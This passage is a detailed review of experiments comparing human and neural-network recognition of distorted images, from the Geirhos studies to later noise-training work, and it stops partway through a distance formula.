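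The new distortions include false colour, which replaces each colour with its opposite but keeps its brightness. A red car becomes greenish but no darker or lighter. To get this right for human eyes, the researchers measured the light from their monitor and calculated how strongly it would stimulate each of the eye's three types of colour receptor. Another distortion, power equalisation, replaces each picture's amplitudes with the average over all test pictures and leaves the phases unchanged. Edges stay roughly where they were, but every picture now has the same balance of coarse and fine detail. A third, rotation, turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

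The paper presents the pretrained networks' results as curves and sorts the distortions into three groups by how far people outperformed the networks. The table also gives people's accuracy at a single strength for most of the distortions.

| Distortion | People's lead | People's accuracy at one strength |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | almost none | 86.6% (88.5% in colour) |
| False colour | almost none | – |
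| Reduced contrast | small | 47.6% at 5% contrast |
| Power equalisation | small | – |
| Phase noise | small | 57.4% at 90 degrees |
| Uniform noise | large | 45.6% at a width of 0.35 |
| Low-pass filtering | large | 49.8% at 7 pixels |
| High-pass filtering | large | 48.5% at 0.7 pixels |
| Rotation | large | 78.5% at 90 degrees |
| Eidolon I | large | 75.3% at a reach of 8 |
| Eidolon II and III | large | – |

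A distortion's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of its difficulty for networks. Phase noise of 90 degrees and uniform noise with a width of 0.35 both reduced people's accuracy to roughly 50%. The networks were only slightly less accurate than people on the phase noise, but the 2017 networks were already at chance on the uniform noise.

The ranking also does not follow how much information a distortion destroys. Rotation destroys none, since a computer can turn the picture back exactly, yet people had a large lead over the networks on it. A convolutional network's shared weights give it some built-in tolerance for objects that have moved sideways but not for objects that have turned, and nearly all its training photographs were the right way up.

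People also did much better than the networks on both low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail, and high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail. If the networks had depended only on high frequencies, they should have coped well with high-pass filtering. They may need both low and high frequencies, or they may depend on particular patterns that both filters disrupt.

The colour results show that the networks could handle some changes that were rare in their training data. Only about 1% of the ImageNet pictures in these 16 categories were greyscale, and false colours must have been even rarer. A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues was surprised that greyscale caused so little trouble without further training. It would therefore be too strong to claim that pretrained networks fail on anything new.

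The order within the ranking's three broad groups is not very reliable. The ranking comes from comparing whole curves, and the size of each gap depends on which distortion strengths and networks the researchers tested. VGG16, for example, performed strongly at low contrast.

The researchers also made the mask's contrast four times as high in the six new experiments as in the 2017 ones, which probably made the task harder for people. This could have narrowed the gaps between people and networks for phase noise and power equalisation, so the mask may account for part of the difference between those distortions and eidolons. It can't explain people's much larger lead on blur, high-pass filtering and rotation, because those experiments used the stronger mask too.

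### How a comparison can mislead

Testing people and models differently can make their abilities seem to differ when they don't. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, using an earlier finding by Ullman and colleagues, who had cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until fewer than half of their participants could name the object. On average, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 between the smallest recognisable piece and the largest unrecognisable one. Computer models tested on the same pieces showed a drop of only 0.14, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the models lack.

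The pieces, however, came from a search for the point where people fail. Funke and colleagues ran the same kind of search with a network, using its own accuracy to choose each crop. The network's output for the correct category then fell by 0.99 at the last step. Both people and the network had a sudden drop, but at different pieces, and the original test had covered only the pieces where people's drop occurred.

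The Tübingen experiments mostly avoid this problem. People and networks classified pictures with the same distortions, at strengths from zero to a level where nearly everyone failed. A network's curve would therefore have shown any sudden failure at a different strength from people. But people chose the twelve distortions, and a test with different ones could have been more favorable to networks. Such a test might resemble the lowest contrasts, where a network receives the exact pixel values even when a picture has only four shades of grey, whereas a person first has to detect the differences between the shades on a screen.

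### Features of the design that held people back

Several features of the design lowered human scores or raised the networks' scores, so they cannot have caused the human lead. Without them, the lead might have been larger.

The brief display and the mask deprived people of eye movements, second looks and much of their feedback processing, all of which they would use in everyday life. This lowered their accuracy even on clean colour photographs. In the 2017 experiment, people recognised 77.5% of the cats and mistook 11.7% of them for dogs, while VGG16 recognised 96.8%. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that some of these pictures showed small animals in the background, which are hard to identify in a fifth of a second. They expected trained people with unlimited time to match the networks on clean photographs, since people had supplied the correct labels.

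The brief display is a sensible, though imperfect, restriction when comparing a network with the brain's first pass through a picture, but it handicaps people when the question is whether they or networks can recognise more of the distorted pictures. Funke and colleagues point out that viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network that processes a picture once and keeps no memory of it.

Mixing the strengths probably lowered human accuracy as well. When every picture in a block has the same amount of noise, people can learn what to look for, but in these experiments a nearly clean picture might follow one that was almost all noise. The 2017 paper cites earlier work on this effect and concludes that it may have underestimated human accuracy. The order of the pictures doesn't affect the networks, because their weights stay fixed.

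The test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the pretrained networks had already trained on the undistorted versions, with the correct labels. The participants had most likely never seen them. This favours the networks, especially when distortion is low and the picture is close to the one they trained on. Familiarity may also have raised the networks' starting scores, which would make their losses look steeper. For VGG16, it is therefore safer to compare its 44.0% at a noise width of 0.1 with people's 75.1% than to compare its loss of 46 points with their loss of 5.

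### Features that favoured people

One participant was an author of both papers and took part in every 2017 experiment except those with eidolons. An author knows the categories and distortions well and has a reason to try hard, which could raise the average of only five participants. But even if the author had named every picture correctly at a noise width of 0.1, the other four would still have averaged 68.9%, 25 points above VGG16. People also had a large lead on eidolons, where no author took part.

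Practice may have helped the other participants too. They practiced for about ten minutes before each experiment. In the 2017 study, when they gave a wrong answer during this practice, they heard a low beep and the screen highlighted the correct category. The networks had no such practice. During the experiment, participants learned only their average score for each block of trials, so they could not tell which pictures they had got wrong.

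People also saw slightly more of each photograph than the networks did, until the researchers corrected this for the six new experiments. People saw 256 by 256 pixels, but the networks processed only the central 224 by 224, or about 77% of the area, so they could have missed part of an object near the edge. However, the networks lost the same area from clean and noisy pictures, and VGG16 was much more accurate than people on the clean ones.

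Under strong distortion, the networks gave nearly all pictures the same few answers. The first reviewer of the 2018 paper suggested that the networks' outputs might simply be badly calibrated, and proposed dividing a network's scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the softmax values more even. If a program then draws the answer at random in proportion to those values, instead of always taking the largest, the answers spread over more categories.

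When Geirhos and colleagues raised the temperature until ResNet-50's answers were as evenly spread as people's, its accuracy at a noise width of 0.1 fell below 10%, compared with 75% for people. Their main comparison took the largest value as the network's answer, which was much more favourable to the network.

### Experience with distorted pictures

None of these corrections accounts for the difference in experience between people and networks. Another reviewer was not surprised that networks did badly on pictures unlike those they had trained on. Funke and colleagues list people's lifelong visual experience as one of the conditions that are hard to equalise, because a network usually learns only from the pictures for one task.

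This advantage clearly favours people and is probably the largest on either side, but it does less to explain the results for unfamiliar distortions such as eidolons and high-pass filtering. People may have learned something more general from the distortions they do meet, or their visual systems may be robust for reasons that have little to do with experience. A comparison with networks trained only on ordinary photographs can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't show whether the networks failed because of their design or because of what their training pictures lacked, so Geirhos and colleagues went on to train networks on the distortions themselves.

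## Training on one distortion and testing on the others (2018)

To separate the effects of design and training data, Geirhos and colleagues trained 20 networks of the same design on different selections of distorted pictures. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion wherever human scores were available, so the design can handle those distortions. But none of these specialised networks matched people on a distortion it had not trained on, except for changes of colour, and they did little better than guessing on an unfamiliar kind of noise.

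### Twenty networks of one design

All 20 networks were versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, modified to have 16 outputs instead of the usual 1,000. The researchers trained them from random weights on 16-class-ImageNet, which has about a fifth as many pictures as the full ImageNet training set. Because some categories are much larger than others, the researchers weighted each picture in inverse proportion to the size of its category, so that an error on a rare category changed the network more than an error on a common one.

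Each of nine networks was trained on one condition: colour photographs, greyscale photographs, reduced contrast, low-pass filtering, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise. Training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training set).

Another nine networks trained for 200 epochs, with uniform noise on half the pictures and one of the nine conditions on the other half. One of these had uniform noise on both halves, so it was a uniform-noise network with twice the training. The last two networks each trained for 200 epochs on eight of the nine conditions, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise.

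Each time a photograph came up in training, a program distorted it at a strength drawn at random from the levels used in the tests. For uniform noise, these were widths of 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. For salt-and-pepper noise, they were 0, 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95% of the pixels. Over 100 epochs, the uniform-noise network was therefore trained on each photograph about 12 times at every width, with a new random pattern each time. When a network was trained on several conditions, the program applied only one to each picture, so no picture was both blurred and rotated, for example.

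The program used the same grey pictures with 30% contrast for salt-and-pepper noise as for uniform noise, so the photographs under the noise were equally faded.

Eidolons are missing from this experiment because the program that makes them was too slow to produce millions of training pictures.

### Specialised networks on their own distortion

Geirhos and colleagues compared all the networks at one intermediate strength per distortion. The table gives the accuracies they reported for people and for the networks trained on one condition. The last column gives the best score among the seven networks trained on neither the tested distortion nor colour photographs.

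| Test | People | Network trained on it | Network trained on colour photographs | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast of 5% | 47.6% | 89.4% | 13.1% | 39.8% (low-pass) |
| Low-pass, 7 pixels | 49.8% | 92.6% | 21.1% | 29.9% (contrast) |
| High-pass, 0.7 pixels | 48.5% | 78.4% | 18.9% | 16.4% (contrast) |
| Phase noise, 90 degrees | 57.4% | 81.4% | 23.3% | 46.6% (low-pass) |
| Rotation, 90 degrees | 78.5% | 89.0% | 36.5% | 43.3% (greyscale) |
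| Uniform noise, width 0.35 | 45.6% | 80.3% | 6.2% | 10.2% (salt-and-pepper) |
| Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels | – | 79.4% | 6.1% | 7.9% (high-pass) |

The specialised networks were more accurate than people by 10 percentage points on rotation and by more than 40 on contrast and blur. They were also more accurate on ordinary colour photographs (96.7% to 88.5%) and greyscale ones (95.6% to 86.6%). But people saw each picture only briefly, so these scores don't show that the networks would beat someone with time to study it.

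Unlike the pretrained networks, the networks trained on a distortion also spread their answers over the 16 categories almost as evenly as people did, even at distortion strengths where these networks were often wrong.

### Why these networks beat people when earlier ones did not

Geirhos and colleagues point out that they closed the gap that Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks left on distorted dog pictures, but they did not run an experiment to find out why.

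The most likely reason is that the training set had more than 200,000 photographs instead of 250. The categories were also easier to tell apart. A blurred outline may be enough to distinguish an elephant from a bicycle, but not a basenji from another small dog.

Training from scratch is a less likely reason, because fine-tuned networks can also outperform people, at least when the categories are broad. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) took a VGG19 network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on noisy and clean pictures from 16 categories. The network then tolerated more noise than any of their 20 participants.

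### Help and harm from other distortions

The specialised networks did much worse on distortions they had not been trained on. Geirhos and colleagues report that, compared with the network trained on colour photographs, these networks did slightly better in a few cases and worse in others.

Training on blur helped more than slightly with two other distortions, raising accuracy on phase noise from 23.3% to 46.6% and on low contrast from 13.1% to 39.8%. The blurred pictures were also grey, which could explain part of the gain, but the network trained on plain greyscale pictures scored only 28.3% on phase noise and 14.2% on low contrast, so most of the gain came from the blur itself. Training on those two distortions helped much less with blur. Accuracy on blur rose from 21.1% to 27.7% after training on phase noise and to 29.9% after training on low contrast.

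In other cases, training on one distortion lowered the score on another. The network trained on rotated pictures scored 8.3% on blur, compared with 21.1% for the one trained on colour photographs. High-pass training lowered the blur score to 11.7%, and blur training lowered the high-pass score from 18.9% to 11.9%. These last two results make sense, because one filter removes the frequencies that the other keeps.

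The two networks trained on noise lost the most accuracy. The one trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on pictures with heavy noise but only 8.1% on clean colour photographs and 9.8% on clean greyscale ones. The one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored about 10% on both clean sets. An eighth of their training pictures had no noise, but those pictures were always at 30% contrast. The clean greyscale test pictures differed from them only in having full contrast, which people would hardly find difficult. Because these networks do poorly even on the original photographs at normal contrast, their failure on unfamiliar noise is less puzzling.

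Vasiljevic and colleagues had seen a similar loss when they fine-tuned a network on strong blur alone, and had avoided it by including sharp pictures. The same remedy worked here: a network trained half on colour photographs and half on images with uniform noise scored 97.9% on clean colour photographs and 84.6% on images with uniform noise.

### Two noises with nearly the same power

The failure to generalize between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise is the most informative result in the experiment, because the two distortions are so similar at the strengths tested.

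For uniform noise of width *w*, the average squared change to a pixel is *w*²/3, so the standard deviation is *w*/√3. At a width of 0.35, this is about 0.20.

Salt-and-pepper noise at 20% sets one pixel in five to 0 or 1, which changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.5. The average squared change is therefore 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05, and its square root is about 0.22. After the contrast reduction, all pixels lie between 0.35 and 0.65, and the result at either end of that range is 0.23, so 0.22 is a good approximation even though few pixels are exactly mid-grey.

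The salt-and-pepper noise is therefore slightly stronger, and applying it to 16% of the pixels instead of 20% would have matched the uniform noise almost exactly. The two also have nearly the same spread of spatial frequencies, so they differ mainly in how the pixel values are distributed. Uniform noise turns a mid-grey area into a mixture of every shade from 0.15 to 0.85. Under salt-and-pepper noise, 80% of the area's pixels stay at 0.5, 10% turn black and 10% turn white.

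A smaller difference is that salt-and-pepper noise replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so a fifth of the photograph disappears. On average, this has the same effect as reducing the contrast from 30% to 24%. The loss of contrast is unlikely to matter much, because the uniform-noise network still scored 29.0% when the contrast was only 5%.

| Training | Epochs | Uniform noise, width 0.35 | Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels |
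|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100 | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Uniform noise | 200 | 89.8% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100 | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Both kinds of noise | 200 | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Colour photographs and uniform noise | 200 | 84.6% | 6.2% |
| Everything except uniform noise | 200 | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| Everything except salt-and-pepper noise | 200 | 71.5% | 13.6% |

These figures rule out several simple explanations for the networks' poor performance on unfamiliar noise. The noise left enough information in the pictures for a network trained on it to name about 80% of the objects. The networks were also used to strong noise, since the uniform-noise network had trained on widths up to 0.9 and the salt-and-pepper network on pictures with 95% of their pixels replaced. The two kinds of noise hardly differ in spatial frequency, so that cannot be the cause either. And ResNet-50 can learn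 to handle both, as the network trained on both kinds of noise scored over 85% on each.

The uniform-noise network had trained on pictures containing pure black and white pixels. At a width of 0.6, 17.2% of their pixels became pure black or white, and at 0.9 even more did. But the other pixels in those pictures were noisy too, so the network had never trained on pictures where scattered black and white pixels were the only distortion. The two specialised networks seem to have learned ways of handling noise that depend on its exact distribution, though the accuracies alone aren't enough to identify those ways.

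### Adding more distortions

A network trained on more than one distortion might learn something more general than a network trained on only one. Geirhos and colleagues paired every other distortion with uniform noise, which they chose because it was among the hardest for all the networks.

Networks trained on pairs of distortions did better on those distortions than the single-distortion networks. For instance, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 87.2% on high-pass pictures and from 81.4% to 87.4% on phase noise. The researchers warn that these gains may come mostly from longer training, because a network trained only on uniform noise also improved, from 80.3% to 89.8%, when they doubled its epochs.

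That comparison is not quite a fair control. Half the pictures in a pair had uniform noise, so in 200 epochs the network was trained on only as many high-pass pictures as the specialised network was in 100, yet it did better on them. The noisy pictures may have helped it learn about the objects, or the slower training schedule may have helped. The researchers cut the size of the weight changes to a tenth at four points during training, and each cut came twice as late in the longer runs. Separating these explanations would require a network trained on high-pass pictures alone for 200 epochs, which the researchers did not train.

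Adding uniform noise to the training pictures did little to improve accuracy on distortions outside the pair. Compared with training on colour photographs alone, it changed accuracy from 21.1% to 25.1% on blur, from 18.9% to 16.0% on high-pass pictures, and from 36.5% to 38.5% on rotation. It raised accuracy on low contrast from 13.1% to 46.3%, but all the noisy training pictures had reduced contrast, so low contrast was hardly a new distortion.

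The two networks trained on eight conditions scored between 71.5% and 95.9% on those conditions. Each condition made up only an eighth of their training, equivalent to 25 epochs, yet the network trained on everything except uniform noise scored 78.6% on salt-and-pepper noise, almost the same as the specialised network after 100 epochs. So a single network can learn many distortions with little loss of accuracy, contrary to what Dodge and Karam had argued.

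On the noise left out of their training, however, these networks scored 11.0% for uniform noise and 13.6% for salt-and-pepper noise, much closer to chance than to a specialised network's roughly 80%. Training on seven other conditions and a very similar kind of noise had closed less than a tenth of the gap between chance and a specialised network's score for uniform noise, and about a tenth for salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that adding distortions to the training set may not be enough, since nobody can train on an unlimited number of them. As an example of human ability, they noted that first-time visitors to a carnival can recognise objects despite the confetti.

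### Whether the failure was to be expected

Geirhos and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One reviewer expected networks to fail on data unlike their training data, and thought the paper added little beyond the observation that new distortions cause errors. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer agreed that it was worth studying exactly where people and networks diverge, but still wanted to know why networks generalize to some distortions and not others.

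The objection is fair when a network is trained on blur and tested on high-pass filtered images, but it is weaker when the two distortions are noises with almost the same power and spectrum. To call the second noise "unlike" the first in advance, one needs a measure of similarity that distinguishes them, and neither human vision nor spatial frequency does.

Later work also suggests that failure is not the general rule. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that training on altered pictures does help when they are perceptually similar to the test pictures, and that this similarity strongly predicts a network's error. Given that finding, someone who had only looked at the two noises would probably have expected training on one to help with the other. The reviewer correctly expected the result, but perhaps for a reason that would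 have led to wrong predictions in other cases.

A more theoretical version of the objection uses the no free lunch theorem, which implies that an improvement on some inputs always comes with a loss on others. Geirhos and colleagues answer that distorted photographs are only a small part of all possible inputs. People do well on many distortions at once, so good performance across distorted photographs must be possible.

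### Missing human scores for salt-and-pepper noise

The experiment had no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, so Geirhos and colleagues relied on informal comparisons, which strongly suggested to them that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise.

Later measurements support this, though under easier conditions. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 48 children and three adults on pictures with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white. The adults' accuracy fell only moderately and was still far above chance at the highest noise level. But they saw each picture for 300 milliseconds instead of 200, had unlimited time to answer, and saw only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. Without noise, these pictures also kept their full contrast. The scores are therefore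 likely to be higher than people would have reached in the 2018 test, but it is hard to imagine that the harder conditions would have lowered them to 6%.

A bigger gap in the comparison is that nobody trained people on salt-and-pepper noise and then tested them on uniform noise. The human score of 45.6% measures how well people cope with uniform noise after a few minutes' practice with it, while the networks' scores measure how much they carry over from one noise to another after training on millions of pictures. People evidently don't need heavy training on either noise, which is impressive, but the experiment didn't test how much practice on one would help them with the other.

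### One test strength

Geirhos and colleagues reported transfer between distortions at only one strength each, and the noise was severe. Networks trained on clean photographs are already at chance at a noise width of 0.35.

If training on salt-and-pepper noise had doubled the width of uniform noise that a network could tolerate, say from 0.10 to 0.20, accuracy at 0.35 might still be close to chance, and the table would show almost none of the benefit. The result shows that transfer falls far short of what people can do, but it doesn't rule out some transfer. A full accuracy curve for each network on each unfamiliar distortion would have been more informative.

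The researchers trained only one network per condition. Training the same design twice from different random starting weights gives slightly different scores, so a difference as small as that between 6.2% and 10.2% is weak evidence that the conditions really differ. The difference between 10.2% and 80.3% is too large to be explained by the starting weights alone.

### One architecture and a smaller training set

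The failure may also be specific to ResNet-50, or to a training set with a fifth of ImageNet's pictures and only 16 categories. A network that has to distinguish a hundred breeds of dog may learn more detailed features than one that can label them all "dog".

The smaller training set is probably not the main cause. The network trained on colour photographs scored 96.7% on new ones but was at chance on uniform noise with a width of 0.35, as were the 2017 networks trained on all of ImageNet. A later test with a wider set of distortions gave a similar result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) trained several ResNet-50 networks on selected distortions from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths to ImageNet test images. With some exceptions, the networks became robust only to the corruptions they had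 trained on. *Navigating Noise* (2023) cites a 2019 study by Kang and colleagues as further confirmation that robustness to one type of noise need not carry over to another.

Architecture affects how well a network tolerates noise. In *HOLE* (2025), salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on small pictures in ten categories from 89.5% to 10.0%, which is chance. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another instead of relying on convolution, fell only from 96.0% to 62.0%. This comparison makes ResNet-50 look like an unfavourable choice for salt-and-pepper noise, but it doesn't show whether a transformer trained on one type of noise would do better on another.

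Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured transfer directly in two other convolutional designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They trained networks on one ImageNet-C corruption at a time, leaving half of every batch clean. For each pair of corruptions, they divided the gain on one corruption from training on the other by the gain from training on that corruption itself, then averaged the results for the two directions. A score of 1 means complete transfer and 0 means none. Applying this calculation to the raw accuracies from 2018, without the 2021 paper's adjustment for accuracy on clean pictures, gives a score of about 0.25 between blur and phase noise and about 0.03 between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise.

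ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had very similar scores, so the pattern of transfer does not seem to depend much on which of the two designs is used. But in both, the noises of ImageNet-C overlapped strongly, and one of them is impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Training on Gaussian noise carried over well to impulse noise, although the two differ about as much as uniform noise and impulse noise do. Clean pictures in the training set cannot fully explain this, because the 2018 network trained half on colour photographs and half on uniform noise still scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise.

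## When training on noise does help with other distortions

Training on noise can make a network more robust to distortions it wasn't trained on, at least when they are milder than those in the 2018 experiment. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and tested it on ImageNet-C. Its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are types of noise, which accounts for part of the gain, but accuracy on the other twelve also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

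### Tuning the noise

Rusak and colleagues added noise to half the pictures in every batch and left the other half clean. Unlike earlier researchers, they tuned the strength of the noise. They fine-tuned separate copies of the network with different standard deviations and also tried drawing the strength at random from a set.

A single standard deviation of about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, worked best for ResNet-50. Noise this strong pushes about a third of mid-grey values past black or white, and it exceeds the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which has a standard deviation of 0.38. Training on a mixture of ImageNet-C's five strengths, from 0.08 to 0.38, gave higher scores on noise but smaller gains on other distortions.

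| Corruption | Pretrained | Fine-tuned, noise of 0.08 to 0.38 | Fine-tuned, noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 67% | 58% |
| Shot noise | 27% | 65% | 59% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 64% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 43% | 47% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 33% | 38% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 41% | 43% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 37% | 42% |
| Snow | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| Frost | 38% | 42% | 44% |
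| Fog | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reduced contrast | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| Elastic warping | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 60% | 62% |

Outside the noise group, performance improved by 8 to 11 points on glass blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur, stayed the same on reduced contrast, and got slightly worse on fog. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low spatial frequencies, so noise training may help mostly with damage to fine detail.

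The score on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, conflicts most directly with the 2018 results. The network was trained only on Gaussian noise, yet it scored almost as well on impulse noise. Fine-tuning barely reduced its accuracy on clean pictures, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

Rusak and colleagues also measured noise tolerance by increasing the noise on each test picture until the network misclassified it. They recorded the size of the noise as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the picture's values. After training on Gaussian noise, the median size rose from 39.1 to 74.9 for uniform noise and from 39.0 to 74.8 for Gaussian noise. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so these increases correspond to a typical change per value rising from about 0.10 to 0.19. The training therefore helped just as much with uniform noise as with Gaussian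 noise, nearly doubling the network's tolerance of each.

### Searching for the worst noise

Gaussian noise might not be the best noise to train on, so Rusak and colleagues built a second, small network to find noise that was harder for the classifier. This generator takes random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into noise values. It processes each pixel separately, so it can change how often small and large values occur but cannot create patterns across pixels. The researchers trained the generator to increase the classifier's errors, and rescaled the noise to a fixed overall size so that the generator couldn't succeed just by making it stronger.

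The resulting noise was much more damaging than Gaussian noise. The pretrained ResNet-50 misclassified half the pictures when the noise size reached about 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

The researchers then alternated between training the generator to produce damaging noise and training the classifier to tolerate it. Half of the images in each batch were clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from saved earlier versions, so that the classifier would remain able to tolerate that noise too. At regular intervals, they also replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch, in case the old one was producing only one kind of noise.

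This adversarial noise training raised the median tolerance of uniform noise to 137.0, compared with 74.9 after training on plain Gaussian noise. But accuracy on the twelve other corruptions, such as blur and frost, was 47.7%, only 0.6 points higher than with Gaussian noise.

In another version, the generator could correlate the noise in neighbouring pixels and so produce small blotches. Accuracy on snow was 39% with this version, compared with 36% with the first. Rusak and colleagues attributed the gain to the blotches looking somewhat like snow. Average accuracy on the twelve corruptions was slightly lower than with the first version, at 47.0%.

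### Other ways of altering the training pictures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues had found a weaker effect in *Adversarial examples are a natural consequence of test error in noise* (2019). They trained an Inception v3 network from scratch with Gaussian noise on every picture, drawing the standard deviation at random between 0 and 0.4. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 42.7%, compared with 38.8% for a network trained without noise. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture with noise of standard deviation 0.4 on half of each batch, which raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 49.5%.

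Most of the difference between those two gains comes from the noise corruptions. On the other twelve, the average score rose by about 4.0 points for Ford and colleagues, from 39.4% to 43.4%, and 4.9 points for Rusak and colleagues, from 42.0% to 46.9%. Noise training from scratch can therefore help with other distortions almost as much as fine-tuning, even without a set share of clean pictures. However, some of Ford and colleagues' pictures had only faint noise.

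Another method from 2019, Patch Gaussian, adds noise only inside a square patch of each picture. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *Improving robustness without sacrificing accuracy with Patch Gaussian augmentation*. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 43.7% on the twelve non-noise corruptions, 1.4 points above the ordinary network.

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues published at about the same time, uses no noise. It applies short chains of simple changes to a picture, such as shifting it or reducing the number of shades, and blends the results. It also trains the network to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture. With AugMix, ResNet-50 scored 50.4% on the twelve corruptions, more than with any of the noise methods. Its scores on noise also improved, from 29% to 41% for Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues cautioned that the training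 changes may overlap with the test corruptions, because reducing the number of shades looks a lot like JPEG compression.

### How this fits with the 2018 failure

Rusak and colleagues attributed the conflict between their results and those of Geirhos and colleagues mainly to noise strength, saying that the 2018 study had used "vastly higher noise severities". The pixel values alone don't support this, because uniform noise with a width of 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.20, less than half that of the best training noise in the 2020 study.

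The 2018 noise was stronger relative to the images because the researchers had cut the photographs' contrast to 30%, which multiplies each pixel value's distance from mid-grey by 0.3. Signal power is proportional to the square of that distance, so it falls to 9% of its original level (0.3² = 0.09). The same noise is then about 11 times as powerful relative to the photograph (1/0.09).

Ignoring clipping, noise of 0.20 on a picture with 30% contrast is thus equivalent to noise of 0.20/0.3 = 0.67 at full contrast. That is about three times the power of the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C and 14 times that of the middle level. ImageNet-C noise is also independent in the three colour channels, so a network can average some of it out, but it cannot do this with a grey picture.

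The 2018 test could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in 2020. The fine-tuned network tolerated a typical change of about 0.19 per value. At 30% contrast, that is equivalent to 0.06, the standard deviation of uniform noise with a width of 0.1. This width is far below the 0.35 used in 2018. The conversion is rough, partly because the network had to choose among 1,000 categories instead of 16.

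But the strength of the test cannot fully explain the difference, because the 2018 network trained on uniform noise performed well on that noise at the same strength. If it had generalized between noises as well as the 2020 network did, it would have performed well on salt-and-pepper noise too. Low contrast may have made the two noises less alike. Black and white pixels are ordinary values in a photograph with full contrast, but they fall well outside the range of one whose values all lie between 0.35 and 0.65.

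Neither group varied the contrast on its own, so this remains a guess, though a later experiment offers some indirect support. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten categories, without reducing the contrast. They varied the share of distorted training pictures from 0 to 100%. With salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels, accuracy on clean pictures stayed near 91% as the share of noisy pictures rose, whereas the 2018 network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored only about 10% on clean photographs. The two experiments also differed in categories, picture sizes and noise strengths, but training on salt-and-pepper noise clearly doesn't have to make a network fail on clean pictures.

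The clean pictures in each batch are a less promising explanation, because networks trained on both colour photographs and uniform noise in 2018 did not generalize to salt-and-pepper noise. Clean pictures might still matter when combined with fine-tuning or milder noise. Rusak and colleagues kept half of every batch clean throughout and did not test how much this contributed.

They found that training from scratch for 120 epochs gave worse results than fine-tuning, but they published no figures and had also changed the learning schedule, so the size of the effect is unknown. Fine-tuning is evidently not essential, given Ford and colleagues' result and a newer one. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) trained a convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, with one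 epoch of noisy pictures after every five epochs of clean ones. The network's average error on corruptions other than noise fell from 47.1% to 43.2% with Gaussian noise and to 43.8% with impulse noise.

Wiemann and colleagues also compared networks trained on only clean pictures, only noisy pictures, or alternating clean and noisy pictures. They tested these networks only on clean pictures and on the noise used in training, so the comparison doesn't show how much clean pictures matter for transfer to other distortions. The number of categories and the size of the training set also differed between the 2018 and 2020 studies, and both remain untested as causes.

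### Measuring how similar two distortions are

How much training on noise helps might depend on how closely the noise resembles the distortion in the test. To study this, *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, introduced a measure of the distance between data augmentations (random changes to training pictures) and the corruptions in a test.

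The calculation uses a network trained on ordinary pictures. Its last hidden layer converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features. Mintun and colleagues subtract a picture's original features from its features after an alteration, then average the difference over 100 pictures. If *f*(*t*) is this average shift for an alteration *t*, the distance is

min over *a* of ‖*f*(*a*) − average of *f*(*c*)‖,

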